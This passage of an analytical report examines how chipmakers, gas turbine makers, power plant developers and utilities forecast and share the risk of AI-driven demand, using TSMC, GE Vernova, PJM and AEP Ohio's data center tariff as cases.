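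Every revision in the table is upward. TSMC's quarterly revenue forecasts have also been consistently too low. In each of the four quarters to September 2026, revenue was at or above the top of the range the company had given three months before. An unbiased forecaster would sometimes be too high, but TSMC did not raise its forecasts enough even after the first few misses.

Part of this may be deliberate, since beating forecasts pleases investors, and Wei said that TSMC "used to be conservative." The revenue figures also measure supply better than demand. TSMC sells nearly every advanced chip it can make, so revenue above forecast means that its fabs produced more or that its prices or product mix improved. And all of these revisions come from the same boom, so they amount to one observation of how TSMC forecasts during a boom. Its forecast for 2028, the year its present spending depends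 on, could still be too high.

When a chipmaker forecasts demand too low, the shortage appears years later. TSMC's capex was $29.8 billion in 2024, less than half of this year's budget. Because of the lead times, its 2023 and 2024 budgets largely determined how many advanced chips it could make in 2026. An analyst pointed out in October 2025 that TSMC's revenue had risen 50% from its 2022 peak while its capex had risen only about 10%. Another analyst said on the January call that TSMC had been unable to meet its AI customers' demand since 2024.

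The unchanged budget in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) is more likely due to timing than to TSMC seeing no need to respond to the latest increase in sales. A company cannot change much of a year's budget in October. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend $19–23 billion in the last quarter to reach its capex range for the year, well above the $15.7 billion of its busiest quarter so far. Any response would appear in the 2027 budget, which TSMC has not announced. Analysts forecast an average of $75 billion, according to Zhang's account in the Chinese press, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

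TSMC's Arizona plans are less firm than its yearly budgets. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment there, for a total of $265 billion. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, but declined to give a schedule because it would depend on the market. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reported a further pledge on December 4. TSMC can slow these plans at little cost until it orders machines and buildings.

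### Who pays for an idle fab

In July Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big" but would not give a figure. An analyst had suggested that demand for the most advanced chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could make. The newsvendor rule, which weighs the cost of having too little capacity against the cost of having too much, helps explain why TSMC holds back from building more despite its high profits.

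Suppose a wafer sells for $100 and costs $30 to make, which is close to TSMC's recent margins. Suppose also that $20 of that cost is for the building and machines, which TSMC has to pay for whether or not they run. Being one wafer short of capacity then costs TSMC $70 of profit, and unused capacity for one wafer costs $20, so TSMC should build for the 78th percentile of its demand forecast. But a customer who can't get a wafer this year may buy it next year. If four out of five do so, and the delay costs TSMC nothing, the average cost of a missed sale falls to $14. TSMC should then build for the 41st percentile, which is below the median.

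The customers wait because they have few alternatives. Wei said in July that changing foundries takes about five years, since a designer has to learn the new process, test chips on it and wait for capacity. The shortage costs the customer far more than it costs TSMC. An AI lab that earns several dollars of revenue from each dollar of compute loses that revenue while it waits, and a rival may take its users.

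A customer therefore has good reason to ask for the top of its range. If it merely forecasts a need for 100,000 wafers and later wants 60,000, the foundry is left with the unused capacity. The foundry knows this, so it plans for less than the customer requests. A customer that expects this may ask for even more, so the gap between requests and capacity is a poor guide to how much customers would buy.

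TSMC's approach to adding capacity has shifted somewhat over the year. It does not normally add capacity to a process once that process has reached its target, but in April it announced three new fabs for its 3-nanometer process, which dates from 2022 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and in October it added a fourth. Analysts had kept asking whether shortages were driving customers to Samsung and Intel, and Wei said in October that he did not want to leave any business to others. If more customers leave, the cost of a missed sale rises, and TSMC should build for a higher percentile of its demand forecast even if the forecast stays the same.

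### Prepayments and long-term agreements

Customers who want more capacity can take on some of the risk. The simplest way is to prepay part of the price before the capacity exists and lose that money if they do not order. In the example above, a prepayment of $15 per wafer cuts the foundry's loss on an idle slot from $20 to $5. The foundry's best choice of capacity then rises from the 41st percentile to the 74th, even though nobody's view of AI has changed. A take-or-pay agreement for the full price would leave the foundry with little risk beyond the customer going bankrupt.

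Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments of $279 billion and Alphabet's supply agreements through 2030 shift risk from suppliers to customers, whatever share of them pays for new fabs. A supplier's expansion under such contracts is mainly evidence of the customer's forecast, because the customer loses the money if demand falls short. TSMC has not gone further and financed its customers' customers, as some chip designers do. Wei said in July that the existing arrangement was working well.

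Memory makers face a different version of the problem. AI processors need large amounts of memory, and memory chips from different makers are closer substitutes than chips built for one design, so their prices move much more with supply and demand. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. He joked that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold too, but his customers could not survive it. TSMC's customers mostly go without when it is short of capacity, whereas memory makers capture much of their customers' losses in a shortage through higher prices, so they have less reason to end it quickly. They also suffer more in a glut, when prices can fall below cost.

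A long-term supply agreement limits both a supplier's losses and its gains. Suppose a memory plant has to earn $50 a unit to cover its costs, and the price will be $90 if the AI boom lasts and $20 if it ends. At even odds the average price is $55, so the plant would make an average profit of $5 a unit. But the maker would lose $30 a unit if the boom ended, so a cautious maker might not build. If a hyperscaler agrees to pay $55 for every unit in either case, the maker earns $5 a unit whether or not the boom lasts. The hyperscaler pays $35 a unit less than the market price if the boom lasts and $35 more if it ends.

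The buyer also gets a plant that might not exist otherwise, which may be worth more to it than the price. But the agreement protects the maker only if the buyer honors it after the market price falls. A buyer overpaying by $35 a unit will want to renegotiate, and a maker that wants its future orders may agree.

### Altman's $7 trillion and Musk's Terafab

Some customers have concluded that chipmakers will always build too little. The largest such bet on record was a proposal by Sam Altman, who in early 2024 sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, about 42 times what TSMC spent on capex in the five years to 2025. He did not raise the money, and OpenAI has bought its compute from other companies. Hyperscalers' commitments have since passed $3 trillion, which makes Altman's figure look less absurd, but those commitments run for up to 20 years and mostly pay for data centers and their contents.

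Elon Musk still plans to build his own chip factory, Terafab, in Texas. By April 2026 he had announced the plan and his companies had signed a deal with Samsung. Analysts on TSMC's call read the plan as a response to tight supply. Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts" and repeated his estimate of two to three years to build a fab and one to two to ramp up production. If construction had started in April 2026, an experienced chipmaker would reach full output between spring 2029 and spring 2031. A newcomer would probably need longer.

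A company that owns both a fab and the AI business that uses its chips bears the full cost of a shortage as well as the cost of idle machines, so it should build more capacity than an independent foundry with the same forecast. But it lacks the foundry's experience, and it has no other customers to use the fab if its own demand falls short.

By October Wei was negotiating with the newcomer. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that TSMC was considering a collaboration, and Wei said it was also assessing Texas for its own expansion. The two sides had not settled who would own a joint factory, but Wei insisted TSMC would have to run it. If Musk paid for the building and machines and TSMC operated them, he would bear the risk of an idle fab, much as a customer who prepays does.

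## Power plants: turbine orders and long-term electricity contracts

The cloud companies that C.C. Wei questioned had started planning their electricity supply five or six years earlier, and a new gas-fired power plant now takes about that long. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that renewables will meet about half of the growth in data centers' electricity use, with gas and coal supplying much of the rest. But gas plants can run day and night, and the few companies that make their turbines publish their order books.

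### From a deposit to a running plant

Developers often reserve a gas turbine for a power plant before they have a site, a construction contract or a gas supply. At a conference in March, GE Vernova (2026), whose equipment generates about a quarter of the world's electricity, said that customers often pay a deposit of 20–25% of the turbine contract to reserve a slot. The company counts the reservation as a firm order 6 to 18 months later, once the customer has chosen a site and started work with a builder. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that turbines take about three years to arrive and about five to start running.

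New customers wait longer for turbines. By July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A plant that needs another two years after delivery would open in 2033. Crosier and colleagues put the lead time for new gas turbines at five to seven years.

The table follows a one-gigawatt plant that costs $2.5 billion, the Goldman Sachs figure used earlier, and assumes that the turbines account for $1 billion of that cost.

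| Step | Time | Total paid by the end | What the developer loses by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot reservation | 6 to 18 months | $200–250 million | At most the deposit, and less if it can sell its place |
| Firm order | About 3 years, until delivery | $1 billion | The difference between what it has paid and the turbines' resale price |
| Construction | Until about 2 years after delivery | $2.5 billion | Most of the $1.5 billion of other equipment and site work |
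| Operation | 20 years or more | $2.5 billion plus fuel | Whatever its electricity sales have not yet recovered |

The developer also needs permits. Applying for them costs little compared with a turbine, but a refusal can leave the developer with a turbine it has no site for. It could probably sell the turbine at a good price today. If AI demand collapsed, resale would offer the least protection, because many developers would be trying to sell at once.

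The deposit is small for a hyperscaler, adding about 0.6% to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, which is about $40 billion including chips. Suppose having the turbines is worth $1 billion to the hyperscaler if it builds, and it loses a $250 million deposit if it doesn't. Reserving them is then worthwhile if the chance of building is above 20%, so a company might reserve turbines even if it thinks it probably won't build.

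### Six years of production

At the end of June, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in slot reservations (GE Vernova, 2026). In October the company reported that the total had reached 122 GW (GE Vernova, 2026). The table, in gigawatts, also uses MarketBeat's account of the company's January call. For new contracts in the third quarter, it uses ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), which gives 52 GW for the first nine months of the year.

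| End of quarter | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Total | New contracts in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 | 21 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 | 20 |
| September 2026 | Not given | Not given | 122 | About 11 |

GE Vernova reached a production rate of 20 GW a year this summer, at which 122 GW would take about six years to build. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily, the company will finish the 122 GW by about the middle of 2031.

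Siemens Energy, GE Vernova's German rival, had a gas turbine backlog of 69 GW at the end of June (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It shipped 6 GW in the quarter and took orders for 15 GW. At that rate of shipment, the backlog would take almost three years to clear, which fits the lead time of three years or more that its executives gave. The gap between the two companies may partly reflect what they count, since GE Vernova's firm orders alone would take 2.7 years.

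The drop in GE Vernova's new contracts in the third quarter is more likely to reflect a shortage of slots than weakening demand, because the company had said in July that it expected to be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of the year. ServerNews also reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. Part of that increase comes from small turbines, which GE Vernova said in July made up more of its orders, but a company running out of customers would not usually be raising prices.

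GE Vernova has also kept raising its forecast of its order book. In January it expected about 100 GW under contract in 2026, which it reached by March. In July it expected at least 125 GW by the end of the year, and in October at least 130 GW.

### How much of this is a forecast about AI

In April GE Vernova (2026) said that traditional customers, such as utilities, accounted for about 80% of the turbine gigawatts it had under contract and data centers for the other 20%. The split was the same in July, so data centers accounted for about 23 GW of the 116 GW then under contract. GE Vernova has about 100 customers in some 25 countries, and its recent contracts include plants in Brazil, Qatar and Vietnam.

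The data center share is also less firm than the rest, according to Strazik's figures from March. Data centers then accounted for 10–15% of 40 GW of firm orders and about a third of 43 GW of reservations, or roughly 5 GW ordered and 14 GW reserved. About three quarters of their capacity was therefore reserved rather than ordered, compared with less than half for everyone else. This is partly because data center companies came late to the market and many had not chosen their sites. Reserving also suits a buyer with a very uncertain forecast.

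Strazik expected data centers to make up about a third of orders in 2026 and to stay near that share for years. The backlog has grown by 39 GW since December, and data centers still account for around 20% of it. The company rounds these figures, so the share may have risen slightly, but this year's growth has come mainly from other customers.

However, the 20% covers only turbines that GE Vernova sells directly for data centers. A utility that buys a turbine because it expects new data centers in its area counts as a traditional customer. Crosier and colleagues report that the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., attributed 40% of the cost of a December 2025 auction to data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028. The full AI share of the turbine backlog is therefore above 20%, but how far above depends on utilities' load forecasts, which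 also have problems.

### The manufacturers' own forecast

Turbine orders reflect what customers expect, but a manufacturer that expands its factories is also forecasting that orders will continue after it has filled the current ones. GE Vernova is risking a modest amount of money on its plan to go from 20 GW a year to 30 GW by 2030. GE Vernova (2025) said in December that the first 4 GW of the increase would come from its existing factories. Half would come from a French plant that makes an older 90 MW model and needs no new investment, and half from getting more out of about 400 new machines, most of them in South Carolina. The company plans to reach 30 GW by adding machines in its existing buildings, and customers' deposits are paying for this.

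In the first half of 2026 the company spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment across all its businesses and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. If orders dried up in 2032, it would have some idle machines but few empty factories. Its expansion is therefore weak evidence that it expects the boom to last.

In December, a Barclays analyst asked Strazik how he balanced the risk of losing market share against the need to keep prices up. Strazik replied that the new capacity would also be used for overhauls. A turbine needs its first major overhaul four or five years after it starts running, and the parts come from the same supply chain as new turbines. GE Vernova expects its fleet of gas turbines that run around the clock to grow from 200 GW to 400 GW in ten years. It assumed that by the mid-2030s overhauls would take up some of the capacity it was adding for new turbines.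 If customers worldwide kept buying about 80 GW a year, it would have to invest more, but Strazik said that discussion was at least 18 months away. The company announced the 30 GW target seven months after this exchange.

This answer explains why the expansion is safe, but not why the company isn't expanding faster. Idle machines would cost it little, while each missed sale loses it the profit on a turbine and on decades of servicing, which Strazik called more lucrative than the turbine itself. Under the newsvendor rule, a company with those costs should build enough capacity to meet a high percentile of its demand forecast. One reason for restraint is that customers who can't get a turbine now may wait for one, as TSMC's customers do. Another is that making more turbines would lower the price of all of them. Strazik also pointed to limits outside his factories, such as suppliers, permits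 and construction crews.

No turbine manufacturer can prevent a glut alone. In 2025, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said it aimed to double its turbine output within two years, after earlier planning a 30% increase. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are all expanding, while Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the United States. Each company's plan may be sensible for its own share of the market, but together they could still build too much, as power companies did in the American gas plant boom around 2000.

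GE Vernova has tried to get longer-term forecasts from its largest customers. In December Strazik said he was asking hyperscalers for the minimum they would need in each year from 2031 to 2035, so they could sign contracts for that amount. He expected at least two to sign during 2026. Such a contract would reveal the low end of a hyperscaler's forecast, and any additional reservations would indicate something about the high end.

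### Contracts shorter than the plants

High electricity prices alone bring in few new plants. PJM pays power companies to have capacity available, and its July 2026 auction covered the year starting in mid-2028. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's forecast of demand for that year had risen by about 2 GW, but the auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply. A developer who ordered a turbine after the auction would get it years too late. The auction also sets the payment for only one year, while the plant's owner needs revenue for decades. A long-term power purchase contract provides that revenue if the buyer signs for long enough.

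Technology companies' electricity contracts vary widely in length. Alphabet's run from two to 26 years. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a closed reactor that Constellation planned to restart at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In 2025 Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, which NextEra planned to restart. These two contracts cover much of the reactors' remaining lives. A new reactor should run for about 60 years, so a 20-year contract would cover about a third of its life.

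Many deals for new reactors are also not yet commitments. GE Vernova signed a memorandum in 2025 for up to $100 billion of small reactors in the United States, but left them out of its backlog forecast.

The gas plant in the earlier example shows who bears the risk after a contract ends. Suppose the plant runs for 25 years, its owner needs an 8% return, and the customer pays for the gas. A payment of $234 million a year for all 25 years would cover the $2.5 billion cost and the return. The table shows how much the owner would still have to recover if the customer paid that amount but left earlier, and what the customer would have to pay to cover everything before leaving.

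| Contract length | Left to recover at $234 million a year | Yearly payment that leaves nothing to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.43 billion | $1.40 billion |
| 10 years | $2.00 billion | $373 million |
| 20 years | $0.94 billion | $255 million |
| 25 years | Nothing | $234 million |

A ten-year contract covers 40% of the plant's life but pays back only a fifth of its cost, because most of the early payments go toward the owner's return. The owner then has to sell power on the open market for the remaining 15 years. In Crosier and colleagues' model of Texas, the price of electricity starts at $30 per megawatt-hour. It reaches $60 after ten years if demand from data centers and other users keeps growing and nobody builds new plants, but falls if supply grows fast enough.

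If gas costs the owner $20 per megawatt-hour and the plant runs 90% of the time, an electricity price of $60 would bring in $315 million a year after fuel. At the end of the contract, that income would be worth $2.7 billion, or $0.7 billion more than the owner has left to recover. At $30, the plant would bring in $79 million a year, and the owner would lose about $1.3 billion. The AI company would bear none of that loss. The owner has made a forecast of electricity prices in the late 2030s and 2040s, which depend on AI demand and on how many other plants get built.

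The customer could take on all of that risk by signing for 20 years and paying $255 million a year, only 9% more than the 25-year rate. If a regulated utility owns the plant, its other customers may pay for the plant's later years, since utilities can usually recover approved costs through all customers' bills.

### Paying for speed

A company that wants power before 2030 can buy smaller machines. GE Vernova sells 30 to 60 MW turbines based on aircraft engines, and customers ordered 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Other suppliers sell piston engines of around 10 MW. In December 2025, an analyst noted that one of the largest suppliers of small generators had just announced plans to more than double its capacity. Smaller machines mostly use more gas per unit of electricity than a large turbine. Strazik said his customers expect to run large turbines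 nearly nonstop for 20 years, so a few points of efficiency matter a great deal to them.

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, are another option, though GE Vernova said in December 2025 that it was two to three years from making its own on an industrial scale. Batteries can smooth the sudden swings in demand that make it hard to run an AI data center on a few generators, but they don't generate power.

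Many developers combine the two approaches. They install engines at the data center, run them until the large turbines are ready, and then keep them as backup in place of diesel generators. The cost of doing this indicates how much they value early compute. If the engines cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, the same as a large gas plant, and let a one-gigawatt data center open three years sooner, the developer pays about $830 million for each year gained, before counting the extra gas and the engines' later value as backup. At the prices used earlier, the chips and building for a site of that size cost about $5.2 billion for each year of their lives. Buying the engines therefore makes sense if the early compute would earn a profit of at least 16% on that cost.

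That test is demanding unless a business believes customers are waiting. It also gives very little information about the long run. A developer who buys engines needs a few good years, starting soon, while one who orders a large turbine for 2031 needs good years well into the 2040s. Engines are easier to sell or move to another site if the expected customers don't appear.

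## Grid connections: load forecasts, queues and deposits

Most data centers that first run on their own engines still want a grid connection later, and many others wait for one before they open. The utility has to build lines and substations for a customer that may never arrive. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that developers can often finish a large data center in 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines take three to seven years. So the utility often has to start building before the developer does, and it needs a forecast of which customers will come.

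### From a request to a charge on bills

A developer asks the local utility for a set amount of power by specific dates. In February the grid operator PJM (2026) listed a data center customer's request to AES Ohio for 100 MW in November 2028 and 1,300 MW by March 2032. AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, according to an *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid. That would nearly triple the utility's peak demand, and the data center customer alone would raise it by roughly 40%.

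The utility then decides how much of the requested load to include in its forecast. AEP, which owns AEP Ohio and several other utilities, told PJM that it started with about 35 GW of requests in Ohio and kept only the customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign a connection agreement. It then counted 60% of the load they had requested, to match the minimum its tariffs made them pay for. AEP included customers that had not yet signed because it can't offer them a connection without new lines, and PJM has no reason to plan the lines until the load is in the forecast.

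PJM combines the utilities' load forecasts and plans transmission lines to meet them. In February it chose a large transmission project for the Columbus area, which AEP (2026) and its partners had proposed the previous August.

The forecast affects electricity bills in two ways. The owners of new lines recover the cost over decades through transmission charges, which households pay too. PJM also uses the forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy at its auctions. Winning plants generally receive the same price, so a higher forecast raises payments to old plants as well as new ones.

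AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 and had to start again in July 2025. Customers that have signed since then expect power by 2030. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at about 128 weeks, or two and a half years. New power plants have their own interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to connect. PJM (2025) expected to take until April 2028 to process the plants that applied by April 2026. PJM (2026) told FERC in July that it had since opened a faster track, limited to 10 large projects a year.

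### One project, four requests

A developer who needs power by 2029 does not know which utility can deliver it, so it asks several. Xie and colleagues call this rational for the developer, but planners overcount demand if they treat each request as a separate project. Queues of proposed power plants are inflated in the same way. Fewer than a quarter of the wind, solar and storage projects in American queues have historically reached operation.

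Suppose a developer plans one 500 MW data center and files requests with four utilities, intending to build wherever it gets power first. Each utility sees a real company with a real plan, but together they count 2 GW of demand. The table shows what happens if the utilities discount the request in different ways.

| How each utility counts the request | Load in each forecast | Total of the four forecasts |
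|---|---|---|
| In full | 500 MW | 2,000 MW |
| At 60%, as AEP did | 300 MW | 1,200 MW |
| At a 25% chance of being the chosen site | 125 MW | 500 MW |
| The same, with a 70% chance that the developer builds at all | 87.5 MW | 350 MW |

Cutting every request to 60% still leaves more than twice the true demand, because that discount accounts for customers using less than they requested but not for duplicate requests. Cutting them to 25% gives the right national total but the wrong figure for all four utilities, since one needs to serve 500 MW and the others nothing. A utility can't build a quarter of a substation, so it either builds for the full request or waits until the developer chooses a site.

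### Successive forecasts of data center demand

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) base their estimates largely on how many servers and chips companies buy, rather than on grid connection queues. They forecast annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh.

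Grid operators and utilities forecast peak demand in gigawatts, starting from customers' requests. The table includes PJM; ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid; and ComEd, Chicago's utility. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up utilities' forecasts across the country.

| Published | Forecaster | What it forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Berkeley Lab | US data center use in 2020 | 73 TWh |
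| December 2024 | Berkeley Lab | US data center use in 2028 | 325–580 TWh |
| April 2025 | IEA | US data center use in 2030 | About 425 TWh |
| 2024 | ComEd | Large loads added by 2040 | About 5 GW |
| 2025 | ComEd | Large loads added by 2040 | 11 GW |
| 2025 | PJM | Data center load added from 2024 to 2030 | 30 GW |
| 2025 | ERCOT | Data center and cryptocurrency load added by 2031 | 33 GW |
| November 2025 | Grid Strategies | Data center load added by 2030, from utilities' forecasts | About 90 GW |

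Crosier and colleagues estimate that actual electricity use was 76 TWh in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, which is growth of about 15% a year. Demand therefore passed Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast for 2020 two years early. Reaching the low end of the laboratory's range for 2028 would take growth of about 18% a year from 2025, and reaching the high end would take about 43%.

Forecasts based on connection requests are higher. PJM and ERCOT alone expected 63 GW of new load. If those sites ran at an average of 60% of their peak, they would use about 330 TWh a year, more than the increase of about 240 TWh that the IEA expected for the whole country. Grid Strategies thought the utilities' total of 90 GW was too high because market analysts expected about 65 GW.

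Forecasters of both kinds have kept raising their forecasts. Xie and colleagues show that the consultancy McKinsey raised its forecast of American data center capacity in 2030 twice between March and December 2024. Crosier and colleagues report that ERCOT now thinks peak demand in Texas could reach 175 GW by 2032, nearly double the record. When a forecast based on requests goes up, an outsider can't tell how much of the increase comes from new projects and how much from duplicate requests for projects already counted.

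### AEP Ohio's test of sincerity

A large-load tariff sets a utility's terms for very large customers, usually with minimum payments over many years. Such a tariff makes requests expensive for developers that don't intend to build. AEP Ohio proposed one in 2024, after receiving about 30 GW of requests beyond the data centers it had already agreed to serve. Its customers' combined peak demand in recent years was 8 to 10.5 GW.

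Ohio's utility regulator chose between two settlements. AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the one it chose. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center business and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association supported the other (PUCO, 2025). The consumer advocate said the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto other customers (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2026).

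AEP Ohio's tariff covers new data centers of 25 MW or more. Its *Data Center Tariff* sets out the steps, and New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the load that remained after each one.

| Stage | What the customer had to do | Load remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original queue | Ask for power | More than 30,000 MW |
| Load study | Name a site it controls and pay $10,000 to $100,000 within 45 days | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
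| Contract | Promise minimum payments for up to 12 years | 5,642 MW |

The reported fall from 30 GW to 13 GW is therefore correct, but it was only the first step. By February 2026, customers had signed for less than a fifth of the original queue.

The contract has a ramp period of up to four years, in which the customer's contracted capacity rises from at least 50% of the full amount to at least 90%, followed by eight years at the full amount. A large customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity each month, even if it uses none. If the 500 MW project signs and charges are $100,000 per megawatt a year, its minimum payments are about $21 million in the first year, $42.5 million a year after the ramp, and $461 million in total. A customer without a high credit rating and plenty of cash has to provide collateral for half of that total when it signs. It also has to reimburse AEP Ohio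 for construction if it cancels, or delays by more than a year, before the connection is ready.

AEP Ohio's tariff lets customers leave for a fee of three years' minimum payments, but only from five years after the ramp period ends. A customer with a four-year ramp who leaves after year nine therefore pays for years 10 to 12, the same minimum payments it would have owed by staying. The only real relief is that the utility may be able to transfer up to a quarter of the capacity to another customer.

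The developer with four copies of one project pays a trivial $400,000 in study fees, but signing all four contracts would commit it to about $1.8 billion. It should drop three copies unless getting power at the right time is worth the cost of the spares.

Even a signed contract does not mean that the customer will probably build. A 500 MW site costs about $20 billion including chips, so $461 million is about 2% of the total. If the connection is worth $2 billion to a hyperscaler that builds, signing is worthwhile whenever its chance of building is above about 19%. A small developer that has a site and no tenant may intend to build but be unable to provide the collateral, so the tariff favors wealthier customers to some extent.

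### What the fall in requests proves

The first drop is strong evidence that much of the queue was speculative. More than half of the load disappeared, even though control of a site and $100,000 are small obstacles for anyone planning to spend billions. In *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), Zach Miller of AEP Ohio said the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers." Some of the missing projects may have been duplicates, but AEP Ohio's figures do not show how many.

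The second drop is harder to interpret because the terms were costly enough to deter a serious customer. A company might have rejected the 12 years of payments or the connection date and built in another state instead. That would reduce demand in Ohio without changing the national total.

Planners may not have been relying on the 30 GW figure before it fell. In the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), Ryan Augsberger, president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, said that AEP had never used the number as a planning forecast and had not reduced the forecast it gave PJM. His association is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. AEP Ohio told the regulator that it would now use the lower figure for transmission planning. Augsberger's account and AEP Ohio's statement can both be true if the forecast already contained a large discount.

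Demand also came back, and by October AEP's contracted large loads had risen 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio (Howland, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, 2026). Together with the 17.9 GW that AEP Ohio had under contract in February, this would make about 28 GW in the state. The project is part of a plan by the Japanese investor SoftBank that also includes about 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*, 2026). After the queue had shrunk by more than 80%, a single customer raised Ohio's contracted load by more than half, so forecasting from a list this short depends on judging a few companies.

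### Federal, PJM and Texas rules

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large loads. On June 18, 2026, instead of writing a national rule, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days, and to report within 30 days how they would find enough generation. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. But one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

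FERC's order to PJM suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW connected to high-voltage lines. It asked for a standard agreement under which the customer helps pay for the grid upgrades it needs. The law firm White & Case describes this as a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's revenue, which resembles a regional version of AEP Ohio's tariff. FERC also said it did not want to disrupt existing deals, so the new terms will mostly apply to future customers.

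PJM asked for more time and filed its proposal on November 16. It wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That would halve the two years it now needs to study a group of power plants. FERC has not yet approved the proposal.

PJM has had less success with rules about who gets power in a shortage. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint seeking to make data centers wait until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them, but FERC rejected it, RTO Insider reports. PJM's board chose a milder plan, in which a large load would either bring its own generation or accept power cuts on request. In October FERC rejected most of that plan too, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026,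 *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

PJM's capacity price has risen from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027. The second price was the maximum FERC allowed, and the auction still left PJM 6.6 GW short of its reliability target. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's states called for an emergency auction, in which technology companies would pay for new power plants under 15-year contracts. PJM's board agreed to work on an emergency purchase. Even with such a contract, a developer that ordered turbines now would not open its plant until the early 2030s.

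Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It requires customers connecting new loads of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study and show that they control a site. They must also disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request that could lead them to withdraw the current one, which helps identify duplicates. In an emergency, ERCOT can have new large loads cut off before households.

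Even so, the amount of load that meets the Texas rules has grown fast. Utility Dive reports that compliant loads with signed letters of agreement at AEP's Texas utility grew from 13 GW in the fall of 2025 to 36 GW a few months later. That exceeds the 33 GW of new data center and cryptocurrency load that ERCOT forecast for the whole state by 2031. AEP's finance chief said hyperscalers made up more than half of the data center load, so many of these customers could afford either to build or to abandon their projects.

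### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for a data center and recovers the cost in equal parts over 40 years. If the data center leaves after 12 years, $210 million is still unrecovered. Finding another customer would be easy in Columbus today but much harder after a collapse in AI demand. If the utility can't find one, its other customers pay the remaining cost through their bills. Minimum payments from the data center shorten the period in which ordinary customers carry this risk, but don't eliminate the risk.

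AEP Ohio's tariff also exempts the data centers that signed up before it took effect. They account for 12.2 GW of the 17.9 GW under contract in February, or about two thirds. A pending rate case could end their exemption. In August the regulator ordered data centers to give AEP Ohio notice before they increase their electricity use, as reported in The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

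Capacity charges arrive sooner, and customers pay them even if the data centers never open. PJM bought about 134 GW of capacity for $16.4 billion in its December 2025 auction. Its market monitor estimated that expected data centers accounted for 40% of that cost, or about $6.5 billion. If the price were below the cap and 2 GW of duplicate requests raised it by $10 per megawatt-day, customers would pay about $490 million more a year. The rise in the capacity price from $29 to $333 per megawatt-day adds about $330 a year for a household that uses 3 kilowatts at peak times, if its supplier passes on the full cost.

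Forecasts that are too low also hurt customers. The chief executive of the utility company Exelon has warned that regions short of capacity could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027. A utility that heavily discounts connection requests in its forecast protects its customers from paying for unused lines, but if the data centers arrive, those customers face higher prices and a less reliable supply until new plants and lines open.

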